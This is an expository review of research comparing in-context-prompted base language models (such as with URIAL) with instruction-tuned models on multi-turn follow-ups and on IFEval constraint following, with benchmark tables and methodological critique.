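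The URIAL prompt can make a model worse at follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added it to the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model's follow-up score fell from 7.18 to 6.48, about twice the drop on opening questions. With only the prompt's rules, the follow-up score was 7.15, so the three demonstrations, which are unrelated to the conversation, caused nearly all of the drop. The base model of the same release trails the tuned one by 1.66 points on follow-ups. If the demonstrations harm a base model about as much, they could explain a good part of that gap.

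One odd result suggests how base models might fall behind in the second turn. With a prompt of unanswered questions, the tuned model scored 4.29 on the first turn and 6.06 on the follow-up. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's own first answer, which gave the prompt one complete exchange. If a base model also treats its first answer as another example, it will tend to copy the answer's form rather than build on its content as the user wants.

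### Mistakes carried over from the first answer

A second-turn score also depends on how good the first answer was. One MT-Bench question asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then for an x where f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, a correct first answer also gives the second. A model that gets f(2) wrong loses that help and has to continue from text containing the wrong value. A low second-turn score may therefore mean that the model is bad at follow-ups, or only that its first answer was poor.

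In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested tuned models on instructions from single-turn benchmarks, split into pieces that a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. Models averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at the start and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Every model did worse, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the drop appeared even in conversations of only two turns. The researchers found that a model that takes a wrong turn early usually doesn't recover.

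*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to identify why a set of multi-turn conversations had ended in a wrong answer. In roughly 70% to 90% of cases, GPT-4o attributed the failure to the answering model's own earlier responses. Some of those responses were wrong, and the model repeated the error. Others were correct when given but became misleading once the user added more information. These figures cover only conversations that failed, and they rely on GPT-4o's judgment of the cause.

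However, the drop that Laban and colleagues found may be due as much to the users as to the models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that their simulated users are passive and never correct a model's wrong assumptions. On this view, the model mostly fails to guess what an unhelpful user wants, and rewriting the user's messages to make their intent clearer recovers much of the lost performance. This matters less for MT-Bench, where the opening question is complete and the model has little to guess.

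Deleting a model's earlier answers and keeping only the user's messages tests whether those answers are harming its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that this often makes little difference to quality in real conversations, since many follow-ups contain enough information for the model to answer without its earlier replies. In multi-turn mathematics, deleting the earlier answers partly restored performance, which suggests that premature answers had been lowering it.

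Deleting the model's earlier answers only works when the user isn't referring back to them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) compared four benchmarks using one model, GPT-5.4, and found that deletion helps less as follow-ups depend more on earlier answers. On a benchmark where the results of tool calls appear only in the assistant's turns, deleting those turns reduced the score to 0%. Many MT-Bench follow-ups also depend on earlier answers, such as the one that asks the model to rewrite its blog post about Hawaii.

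### Giving both models the same first answer

A better test on MT-Bench would give both models the same first answer. The prompted base model and the tuned model would both continue from the tuned model's first answer and, in a separate run, from the base model's, and GPT-4 would grade only the follow-ups. If the gap disappeared, the base model's weak follow-ups would mostly come from its weak first answers, whereas a remaining gap would mean that the prompted model is worse at continuing a conversation.

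Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on chat models in *MT-Eval*. They compared conversations where the model had written all the earlier answers itself with ones where GPT-4 had written them and people had checked them. The checked answers helped a great deal on tasks where the model had to recall earlier information or apply a series of changes to the same request, but only slightly where the user asked several questions about one topic.

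They gave two reasons for the improvement. The checked answers contain no errors for the model to carry over, and they serve as good examples of how to answer. The second reason would complicate the test for a base model, because a tuned model's first answer would act as a fourth demonstration, probably a better one than the base model could have written. An improvement might then come from the example as well as from the absence of mistakes.

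*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) separates some of these effects by testing models with three kinds of history: the model's own earlier answers, a fixed conversation written by GPT-5.5, and the same fixed conversation with the substance of the assistant's answers removed. On tasks where the user keeps changing details such as room assignments, dates or budgets, models usually did better with either fixed history than with their own, because their own summaries had kept outdated values that interfered with the correct ones. On another group of tasks, the fixed history helped only when it included the assistant's answers, apparently because good answers repeated safety or compliance conditions that the user had mentioned in passing.

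Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on a prompted base model. A rough substitute is to compare models in Zhao and colleagues' results whose opening answers received similar grades. Six of the tuned models scored between 7.1 and 8.3 on opening questions, averaging 7.74, and five of the prompted base models scored in the same range, averaging 7.81. On follow-ups, the tuned group averaged 6.95 and the prompted group 5.95. This one-point gap is about half the 2.04-point gap in the whole table.

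This comparison mixes models with different weights, and equal grades don't guarantee equally good answers. URIAL's demonstrations teach a style that GPT-4 seems to reward, and GPT-4 misses many mathematical errors. A prompted model's first answer might therefore contain more mistakes than a tuned model's answer that got the same grade, and those mistakes would carry over to the follow-up. Still, weak first answers probably don't explain the whole gap.

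### Tuned models and long conversations

Even tuned models usually answer a question less well in the middle of a conversation than on its own. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with requests from AlpacaEval, a widely used single-turn test. The study put related questions, with GPT-4's answers, before each request to make conversations of up to eight user turns. Each model answered the final request twice, once at the end of the conversation and once on its own, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. If the conversation made no difference, a model's conversational answers would win about half the time.

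Nine of the ten models had win rates below 50%, including the tuned Llama-3.1-8B (40.2%), the tuned Llama-3.1-70B (36.5%), GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and GPT-5.2 (47.6%). The exception was Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, at 53.2%. Each model is its own baseline, so good answers in general don't mask a weakness in conversation.

TurnWise avoids the problem of inherited mistakes because the model being tested did not write the earlier answers. Graf and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the quality of those answers by replacing GPT-4's with ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The scores changed by about two points at most, and their conclusions about which models were better stayed the same.

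The test is narrower than MT-Bench, though. Every request in it makes sense without the earlier turns, so that the model can also answer it alone. The test therefore measures whether a conversation distracts a model, not whether the model can revise or build on its earlier answers, as MT-Bench's follow-ups often require. Graf and colleagues tested only tuned models, so the results don't show whether the performance of prompted base models drops more.

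They also tried to fix the weakness with training. An early version of Olmo 3 7B, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, won 30.1% of its comparisons. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 synthetic conversations, it won 42.9%, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Adding multi-turn examples during preference training instead raised the win rate less, from 35.0% to between 41% and 44%, but left the MMLU score unchanged.

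Much of the gain from fine-tuning did not require multi-turn training data. Fine-tuning on a slightly different mixture of 10,000 conversations raised the win rate from 30.1% to 41.9%. When Graf and colleagues cut every conversation in that mixture to its first exchange, the win rate still rose to 40.2%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that good single-turn training data can improve follow-ups. Multi-turn data made more difference on a second measure, which compares a model's conversational answers with GPT-4's single-turn answers. On that measure, the win rate rose from 10.0% to 16.9% with one-turn data and to 20.7% with conversations cut to two turns. Conversations of up to eight turns gave the same result as two.

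## Do more or better examples in the prompt close the gap?

Examples that include a follow-up question close at most about half of the second-turn gap, and adding more single-turn examples makes follow-up answers worse. Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of example on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning the same models on the same kind of single-turn examples did improve their follow-up answers.

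### Demonstrations with a follow-up

Zhao and colleagues built two-turn examples to give the base models a follow-up to imitate. They drew questions and answers at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 examples that GPT-4-Turbo wrote by combining pairs of skills, and had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each. They extended URIAL's own three demonstrations in the same way. In some prompts, they also put a short label above each group of examples to separate single-turn from two-turn ones.

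| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, first turn | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second turn | Llama-3.1-8B, first turn | Llama-3.1-8B, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL extended to two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and 3 two-turn examples | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| The same, with labels | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and 6 two-turn examples | 7.18 | 5.89 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
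| The same, with labels | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| Tuned model, no demonstrations | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

The best prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.71, closing 58% of the gap to the tuned model. The same prompt raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's score from 5.55 to 6.31, closing 46% of the gap.

These shares are probably slightly too high, because they come from the best of five prompts, all scored on the same 80 questions. Averaged over all five, the two-turn prompts closed 46% of the gap for Llama but only 22% for Mistral. Six examples were no better than three. The labels helped both models with three two-turn examples, but with six they slightly lowered Mistral's score and barely changed Llama's.

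With the best prompt, the base models' scores dropped about as much from the first turn to the second as the tuned models' did. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 0.51 points with the prompt and 0.54 after tuning, and Mistral-7B-v0.2 dropped 0.89 and 0.85. The tuned models still led by about a point on both turns. This suggests that much of the base models' extra weakness on follow-ups came from never having seen one in the prompt, and that the remaining gap was a general difference in answer quality. But the result covers only two small models and one favourable prompt, and nobody seems to have repeated it on GPT-4-Base or Llama-3-70B, where the second-turn gaps were largest.

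### Up to 250 examples

Base models now accept long prompts, so the next thing to try is more demonstrations. Mistral-7B-v0.2 accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for about 50 SkillMix examples, and Llama-3.1-8B accepts 128,000, enough for more than 200. Zhao and colleagues tested up to 50 single-turn examples on Mistral and up to 250 on Llama. For each number of examples, they drew five random samples and tested with and without URIAL's own demonstrations.

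First-turn scores rose over the first 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off, and on Llama-3.1-8B they fell slightly beyond 100. Keeping URIAL's demonstrations made no significant difference. Three random SkillMix examples did as well as URIAL's three on Mistral and better on Llama. Lin and colleagues had found that eight demonstrations did worse than three, but their eight were not from SkillMix. Zhao and colleagues got worse results with examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger but lower-quality set, than with URIAL. Adding examples seems to help only if they are good, and only up to a limited number.

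Second-turn scores, by contrast, kept falling as the researchers added examples, and dropped below the scores of the base models with no prompt. Zhao and colleagues think the model learns to answer a single question and does not adapt when the conversation continues. This is plausible, since a prompt with 50 single exchanges is strong evidence that each new question starts a new conversation.

The same levelling-off appears on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 single-turn requests. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that a grader prefers to GPT-4-Turbo's, after a correction for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2 got most of its gain from the first example. It scored 2.9% with no examples, 12.0% with one random SkillMix example and 14.9% with ten, then stayed between 12% and 14% up to fifty. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.0% with none, 8.7% with one, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty.

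### Choosing the examples

Randomly chosen examples might limit the prompt's performance, so Zhao and colleagues also searched for good ones. They tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration in URIAL, ran MT-Bench on every prompt with GPT-4-Turbo as a cheaper grader, and kept the example with the highest first-turn score. They then repeated this for a fifth and a sixth demonstration, considering only examples that had scored above a threshold. This greedy search never reconsiders an earlier choice.

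On Llama-3.1-8B, the first-turn score rose from 6.95 with URIAL to 7.61 with one added example, 7.77 with two and 7.81 with three. The three examples closed 65% of the gap between URIAL and the tuned model, which scored 8.27. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the first added example raised the score from 7.00 to 7.52, closing about half the gap to the tuned model, and the next two lowered it slightly. On both models, adding one well-chosen example worked as well as adding random examples, even at whichever number of random examples scored highest.

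However, the search chose examples by their scores on the same 80 questions used to report the results, so some of the gain is likely to be overfitting. AlpacaEval 2.0 offers a partial check, where the added examples raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to between 8.2% and 8.6%. For Mistral, one or two added examples lowered the win rate from 8.2%, and three raised it to 8.6%. With three random SkillMix examples and no URIAL demonstrations, the two models did better, reaching 11.6% and 12.5%. If the two sets of runs are comparable, URIAL's own demonstrations may lower scores on that test.

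The chosen examples also transfer poorly to other models. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar search over Evol-Instruct examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2, then tried the best ones on two other base models. On Mixtral-8x22B, the first-turn score went from 8.28 with URIAL to 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58 as they added one, two and three examples. On a version of Llama-2-7B, it went from 5.19 to 5.56, 5.57 and 5.10. The best examples seem to depend on the base model, perhaps because of its pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues suggest this could also partly explain why URIAL does badly on newer models, which Lin and colleagues did not have when they wrote the prompt.

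Another approach is to improve the style of the examples. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) scored each candidate example by how much adding it to the prompt changed the grades of an untuned model's answers. GPT-4o then rewrote the 20 best factual candidates in several styles. The original versions raised the average grade by 0.18 points but lowered the grade for engagement. Versions with a greeting, numbered steps and a summary, a human tone and more detail raised the average by 1.02 points. This fits the finding that URIAL's styled answers beat plain ones.

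The gains over existing prompts were much smaller. Hua and colleagues beat the best alternative they tested by at most 0.32 on MT-Bench, with 3.85 against 3.53 out of 5, and by 0.22 on just-eval-instruct. Much better examples improved the answers only a little, which suggests that prompts of this kind are near their limit.

It is also unclear how much matching the examples to the question helps. Han found that retrieved examples did much better than random ones. But *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, found almost no difference between the two for nearly all models and tasks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Han tested open-ended chat with a base model, where a similar example may show the model what kind of answer to write.

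### Training on the same examples

The comparisons so far set a prompted base model against an official instruct model, which was trained on far more data. A fairer test gives both methods the same examples, so Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the two base models on random samples of SkillMix, from 3 examples up to all 4,000, and compared them with the same base models prompted with up to 50 or 250 examples.

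With Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well on opening questions with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, the prompt was full, so only fine-tuning could keep improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better than fine-tuning with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, which used 20 to 30. Prompting is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has a few dozen good examples and needs only single answers.

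On follow-ups, however, fine-tuning beat prompting for both models. The gap grew with the number of examples, because adding the same single-turn examples raised the fine-tuned models' scores and lowered the prompted models'. This is probably because the fine-tuned model reads only the conversation, while the prompted model also reads dozens of unrelated exchanges and continues all of that text.

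The improvement with more data is partly due to extra passes over the data, because Zhao and colleagues trained for six passes with up to 300 examples and 15 passes with 1,000 or more. The type of data also matters. Huang and colleagues' Alpaca models, trained on far more single exchanges, remained poor at follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues found that Evol-Instruct examples gave clearly worse results than SkillMix on both turns, whether used in the prompt or for fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning difference was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral.

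Preference training may account for some of the advantage that official instruct models keep. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) compared URIAL with official instruct models on just-eval-instruct, a single-turn test. Across the five qualities other than safety, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 after tuning. EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, averaged 4.27 with URIAL and 4.29 after tuning.

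The smaller models showed the same pattern, with 2.70 and 4.20 for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.96 and 3.28 for EuroLLM 1.7B. The Llama models had been through preference training and the EuroLLM models had not, which Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest could explain the difference. The two families also differ in their pretraining data and tuning, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation. If they are right, a prompt with a few good examples can stand in for supervised fine-tuning on single questions, but not for the preference training that follows it.

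### How long the prompt's influence lasts

To explain the gap, Zhao and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities on a set of fixed answers. URIAL's effect on these probabilities faded after a few tokens, while the effect of fine-tuning lasted throughout. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If two models give the next token x the probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly, and large when P gives a high probability to tokens that Q makes unlikely.

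Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, saw the prompt's effect fade in the same way with 100 examples from another dataset and three base models, including Llama-2-7B. They also compared two prompts with different demonstrations. At the markers between question and answer, and in the first tokens of the answer, adding demonstrations made a large difference, but changing which demonstrations were used made very little. This suggests that the demonstrations mostly signal that the model should now answer, and that their specific content matters less.

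Liu and colleagues built a method on this finding. The model writes the first ten tokens of its answer with the demonstrations in the prompt, and the program then removes the demonstrations. To keep some of their effect, it copies the model's internal state at the markers from the version with demonstrations. Liu and colleagues report better grades than with ordinary demonstrations on two single-turn tests, using much less computation. The demonstrations may still help after ten tokens through the copied state, but they clearly don't need to stay in the prompt.

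These measurements help to explain the near-tie on opening questions, where a base model's main problem is that it may not answer at all. A good start to the answer fixes that. The measurements may also help to explain the results on follow-up questions. Once the answer has begun, a prompted model behaves almost exactly like the base model, so whether it keeps to something the user said two messages earlier depends only on the base model's own tendencies.

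But the KL measurement can't establish this, because it included no follow-ups. It is also a flawed measure of how a model answers a single question. Both models read the same good answer, so by the tenth token that answer was guiding the unprompted model. A base model writing its own answer could drift off course in a way this test would miss. The size of the divergence is also a poor guide to quality. Fine-tuning on three examples moved the model much further from the base model than the prompt did, yet the fine-tuned and prompted models scored about the same on opening questions.

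Finally, the model fine-tuned on all 4,000 examples was trained on the 25 answers used in the test, because the researchers took both sets from SkillMix. This may explain some of the gap between it and the base model.

### Do the demonstrations get in the way?

URIAL's demonstrations also lowered both scores of the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and the drop looked larger on the second turn. But the published second-turn score of 6.48 may be a misprint for 6.84. Zhao and colleagues report a first-turn score of 7.58 and an average of 7.21 for that row, which requires a second-turn score of 6.84. The averages in the other rows match their scores.

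The drop on follow-ups was therefore somewhere between 0.34 and 0.70. If it was 0.34, it equals the drop on opening questions, and the demonstrations did not hurt follow-ups more. The lower figure is more likely, because the tuned model scored 6.82 on follow-ups with the rules and one demonstration and 6.84 with two, so a sudden fall to 6.48 with the third would be odd. The control is thus weak evidence that unrelated demonstrations interfere with follow-ups in particular. Better evidence is that base models' second-turn scores fall as examples are added.

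Other models may also react differently. *FewMMBench* found that demonstrations gave tuned models only marginal gains and sometimes a small loss, while some base models gained more than ten percentage points. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested 12 models on two tasks and found that demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news texts but only 3.4 on legal texts. Of the ten models with valid results, Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both tasks and one other model got worse on legal texts only. Neither study used conversations, but their results are a reason not to assume that every tuned model loses as much as this one version of Mistral did.

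### Thirty dialogues in the training data

If a base model mainly needs to see what a follow-up looks like, a few dialogues in the training data should help too. *LIMA* (2023), the source of the 1,000 examples that Huang and colleagues used, reports a test of this. The researchers first fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on those examples, all single exchanges. They then held ten live conversations with it and labelled each response as a failure, a pass or excellent. The model often referred correctly to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges.

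They then added 30 dialogues to the training set, ten they wrote and 20 they edited from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They trained a new model from the same base on all 1,030 examples and repeated the ten conversations with the same prompts. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. The new model did significantly better in seven of the conversations and tied in the other three.

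In one conversation, the user first asked the model to be a scientist with a time machine. The original model chose to watch the first Moon landing. When the user asked for a fictional essay, it repeated most of its first answer, and when the user complained that it had not described the landing, it repeated the same opening sentences before adding new ones. The model trained with dialogues wrote an actual story, set in ancient Egypt. It then gave the story a title about astronauts and aliens, and when the user objected, it admitted that the story had neither.

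The original model tended to repeat its first answer, as a base model might if it treated that answer as one more example to copy. The improvement is large for 30 dialogues, and too large to be chance alone. But the test covered only ten conversations, and nothing indicates that the people labelling the responses were blind to which model wrote them. *LIMA* takes the result as support for the idea that the ability to converse comes from pretraining and needs only a little further training to bring it out. The result fits well with the effect of three two-turn demonstrations on Llama-3.1-8B, although the prompted model stayed further behind.

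### Prompts that tell a tuned model to wait

Tuned models have a related problem, which is that they do much worse when a user reveals a task in pieces, and prompts have had mixed success in fixing it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried prompts and then training. They used 103 grade-school mathematics problems from Laban and colleagues' benchmark, with ten simulated conversations for each.

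One prompt told the model not to guess missing values and to answer only once it had them all. Another made it begin every message by stating whether it was ready to answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the information in one message | 60.2 | 71.5 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 89.4 |
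| In pieces | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| In pieces, told to wait | 29.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| In pieces, readiness statement | 27.2 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 68.2 |
| In pieces, after training | 60.4 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 82.4 |

Both prompts lowered the accuracy of the three smaller models and raised that of the two larger ones by up to seven points. Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that such methods are not enough, though the prompts recovered up to a quarter of the loss for the larger models. They also had a judge decide when the model could answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all five models got worse. With the model as its own judge, four got worse, and Llama-3.1-8B fell to 4.4%.

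They trained each model in two stages. First, they fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for the missing detail, then gives a correct answer that the model itself had produced when given all the information at once. In the second stage, they ran two copies of the model on the same problem. The original copy got all the information in a single message, while the copy in training got it in pieces and wrote its own replies along the way. They adjusted the second copy to bring its next-token probabilities for the final answer closer to the original's.

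On Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second raised it to 71.7%. The second stage reached only 60.0% when the intermediate replies came from a fixed set instead of the model itself. Across the five models, training recovered between 75% and 100% of the accuracy lost by splitting the problem up. It did little harm to accuracy on problems given in one message, except on Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy fell from 60.2% to 52.6%. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* took a similar approach with reinforcement learning, using the model's single-turn ability as the reference for its multi-turn answers. It also reports better conversations without a loss on single questions.

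The simulated users were cooperative, and most never corrected themselves. In a small test with 20 problems where users first gave false values and corrected them later, the trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5%, compared with 71.0% when users made no mistakes. After a little extra fine-tuning on each task, the gains also carried over to writing database queries and calling software tools. On database queries, Llama-3.1-8B went from 31.4% to 62.0%.

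These were tuned models, though, and the prompts contained instructions but no examples. Base models also gained almost nothing from URIAL's written rules, but seeing a complete exchange with a follow-up did help them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an example conversation in which the assistant waits for the missing details would have helped the smaller models.

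## Can prompted base models obey precise constraints?

Prompted base models are poor at obeying precise constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. The 70B base model with URIAL met every constraint in 22.2% of the prompts, while the official chat model did so in 36.4%. At 7B, the base model did worse with URIAL than with no prompt. On just-eval-instruct, which a language model grades, the same prompted 70B model had scored higher than the chat model.

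### How IFEval checks an answer

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a test that needed neither human judges nor a language model as grader. People can disagree about whether an answer has a funny tone, but a short program can count its sentences. They chose 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, including:

- **Length:** write at least, around or at most a given number of words or sentences.
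- **Keywords:** include certain words, avoid others, or use a word a given number of times.
- **Format:** put the whole answer in JSON (a structured data format), use an exact number of bullet points, or add a title in double angle brackets.
- **Case and punctuation:** write only in capitals, only in lower case, or without commas.
- **Opening and ending:** repeat the request word for word before answering, or finish with an exact phrase and nothing after it.

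They wrote the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to ordinary requests. They used a language model to remove prompts that made no sense, such as one asking for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and to vary the wording of the rest. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand. The 541 prompts contain 834 instructions, according to *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), or about 1.5 each.

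IFEval reports instruction-level accuracy, the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction.

Failures add up quickly when a prompt contains several constraints. One prompt on the documentation page *IFEval* bans commas, asks for at least three highlighted sections and sets a word count. If a model follows each kind of instruction 70% of the time, and success on one doesn't affect success on another, it will meet all three constraints about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A model that follows each instruction 85% of the time will meet all three about 61% of the time. The gap between the two models is 15 points on single instructions and 27 points on the whole prompt.

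The effect is smaller across the whole test because most prompts have fewer than three instructions. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions and followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. PaLM 2 Small, a weaker model from Google, got 55.8% and 43.1%.

Each accuracy also has a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose version also checks seven edited copies, made by removing the asterisks used for bold and italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The answer passes if the original or any copy passes. This is meant to avoid failing a model for opening with "Sure, here it is:" or putting a required phrase in bold. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring will also pass some answers that should fail. For example, an answer over its word limit may fall under it once the first line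 is removed.

### Llama 2 on IFEval

The table gives the prompt-level accuracies, in per cent, that Huang and colleagues report. The "alternative prompt" is the one that did best on just-eval-instruct for each model size. At 7B it was URIAL without the Markdown symbols. At 13B it used different markers around each query and answer, and at 70B it used the same markers and demonstration answers written by GPT-4.

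| Version | 7B, strict | 7B, loose | 13B, strict | 13B, loose | 70B, strict | 70B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 17.9 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 29.9 |
| Base with URIAL | 14.2 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 29.2 |
| Base with alternative prompt | 11.8 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 14.2 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 22.0 | 22.7 | 28.8 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
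| Official chat model | 29.8 | 40.5 | 32.7 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 43.6 |

The chat model beat the URIAL-prompted base model by 14 to 16 points of strict accuracy at every size. Even the 70B base model scored only 22.2% with URIAL and 25.9% with the alternative prompt, both below the 7B chat model's 29.8%. Even the largest chat model failed almost two thirds of the prompts.

The model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples did about as well as the URIAL-prompted model at every size and far worse than the chat model. The model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 56,000 examples did much better, and at 70B it matched the chat model on strict accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that a small set of questions and answers is not enough to teach a model to follow instructions, which counts against the idea behind LIMA that a thousand good examples are enough.

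The number of examples may not be the only reason. Alpaca's answers come from GPT-4 and LIMA's from people, so the two sets also differ in content. Huang and colleagues trained for 15 passes over LIMA and three over Alpaca, which still gave the Alpaca models about 11 times as many training examples in total. But *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also found that training on a full dataset consistently gave better IFEval results than training on smaller subsets selected for quality, although the subsets did better on tests of knowledge and answer quality. It suggests that following instructions depends on how broad the training data is.

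Alpaca's advantage on IFEval did not carry over to MT-Bench, where the Alpaca models scored slightly lower than the LIMA models on follow-up questions. Training on thousands of single exchanges seems to help a model obey constraints but not continue a conversation, so these two weaknesses of prompted base models may need different training.

### Why URIAL can score below no prompt

Some of the differences between the prompted and unprompted models are small enough to be due to chance. On strict accuracy, the 7B base model met every constraint in about 97 prompts without URIAL and 77 with it. The 13B model did so in about 103 without it and 95 with it, while the 70B model did so in about six more prompts with URIAL than without. However, the alternative prompts lowered strict accuracy further at 7B and 13B, and URIAL's loose accuracy was below the unprompted model's at all three sizes. URIAL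 doesn't seem to help with constraints, and it probably hurts the smaller models.

One possible explanation is that the model copies the style of the demonstrations even when the user asks for something else. Zhao and colleagues print URIAL's answer about deep-frying a turkey, which greets the user, gives eight numbered steps and ends with safety advice. An answer that opens with such a greeting will fail any instruction to write entirely in JSON or lower case, or to repeat the request before answering. Numbered steps will fail an instruction to use an exact number of Markdown bullet points, and a friendly last line will fail an instruction to end with an exact phrase. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report only total scores, so we can't tell whether URIAL did worst on these kinds of instruction.

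Loose scoring, which removes the first and last lines, partly tests whether the greeting and closing line are URIAL's main problem. If they were, its score should rise more than the others when the scoring changes from strict to loose. At 7B it rose by only 3.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the unprompted model and 10.7 for the chat model. The chat model apparently loses more points to its opening and closing lines than the prompted model does, and it still does better overall. But loose scoring can't undo a numbered list or an answer of the wrong length, and it can't cleanly remove a greeting that shares a line with the rest of the answer.

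The results at 70B fit the explanation better. The alternative prompt replaced URIAL's answers with GPT-4's, which never greet the user or offer further help. Strict accuracy rose from 22.2% to 25.9%, while loose accuracy barely changed, from 29.2% to 29.4%. One would expect this if URIAL's greetings and closing lines lowered strict accuracy by about four points. The prompt also had different markers, but at 13B, where only the markers changed, accuracy fell. The gain at 70B is only about 20 prompts, though, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

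Another possible explanation, also an inference, is that the unprompted model meets some constraints by accident. Base models often repeat the question, and IFEval has an instruction to repeat the request before answering. A question that asks for a keyword usually contains it, so repeating the question can also satisfy a keyword instruction. Rambling text may reach a minimum word count. URIAL stops much of this behaviour, so it could remove some accidental passes without adding enough real ones to make up for them.

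Huang and colleagues' data give little support to the idea that a base model writes longer answers without a prompt. On just-eval-instruct, the 7B base model's answers averaged 137 words without a prompt and 212 with URIAL. But an average can hide a few very long answers among many short ones, and IFEval's requests differ from those in just-eval-instruct.

Other evidence also suggests that a low IFEval score means little. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that ChronoGPT-Instruct, a small tuned model, averaged 25.0% across the four IFEval scores. Huang and colleagues found that the unprompted Llama-2-7B averaged 26.5%. The two studies may have used different settings, but an untuned model that often doesn't answer the question can evidently score in the twenties.

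To measure accidental passes, researchers could delete the constraints from the prompts, have the model answer the remaining requests, and check the answers against the deleted constraints. Running this test with and without URIAL would show how much of the unprompted model's lead comes from such passes.

### When examples and instructions conflict

Research on other models supports the idea that examples can override instructions. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can switch from following an instruction to following a pattern when repeated demonstrations contradict the instruction. Standard ability benchmarks were poor predictors of which models would switch. URIAL is a milder case because its three demonstrations contradict only some of the instructions a user might give.

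A model's own earlier answer can have a similar effect. In one example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a user asks Qwen3, a tuned model, how to call a function inside another function in Python, and gets a long tutorial. When the user then tells the model to reflect on its response, it writes another tutorial in the same style instead.

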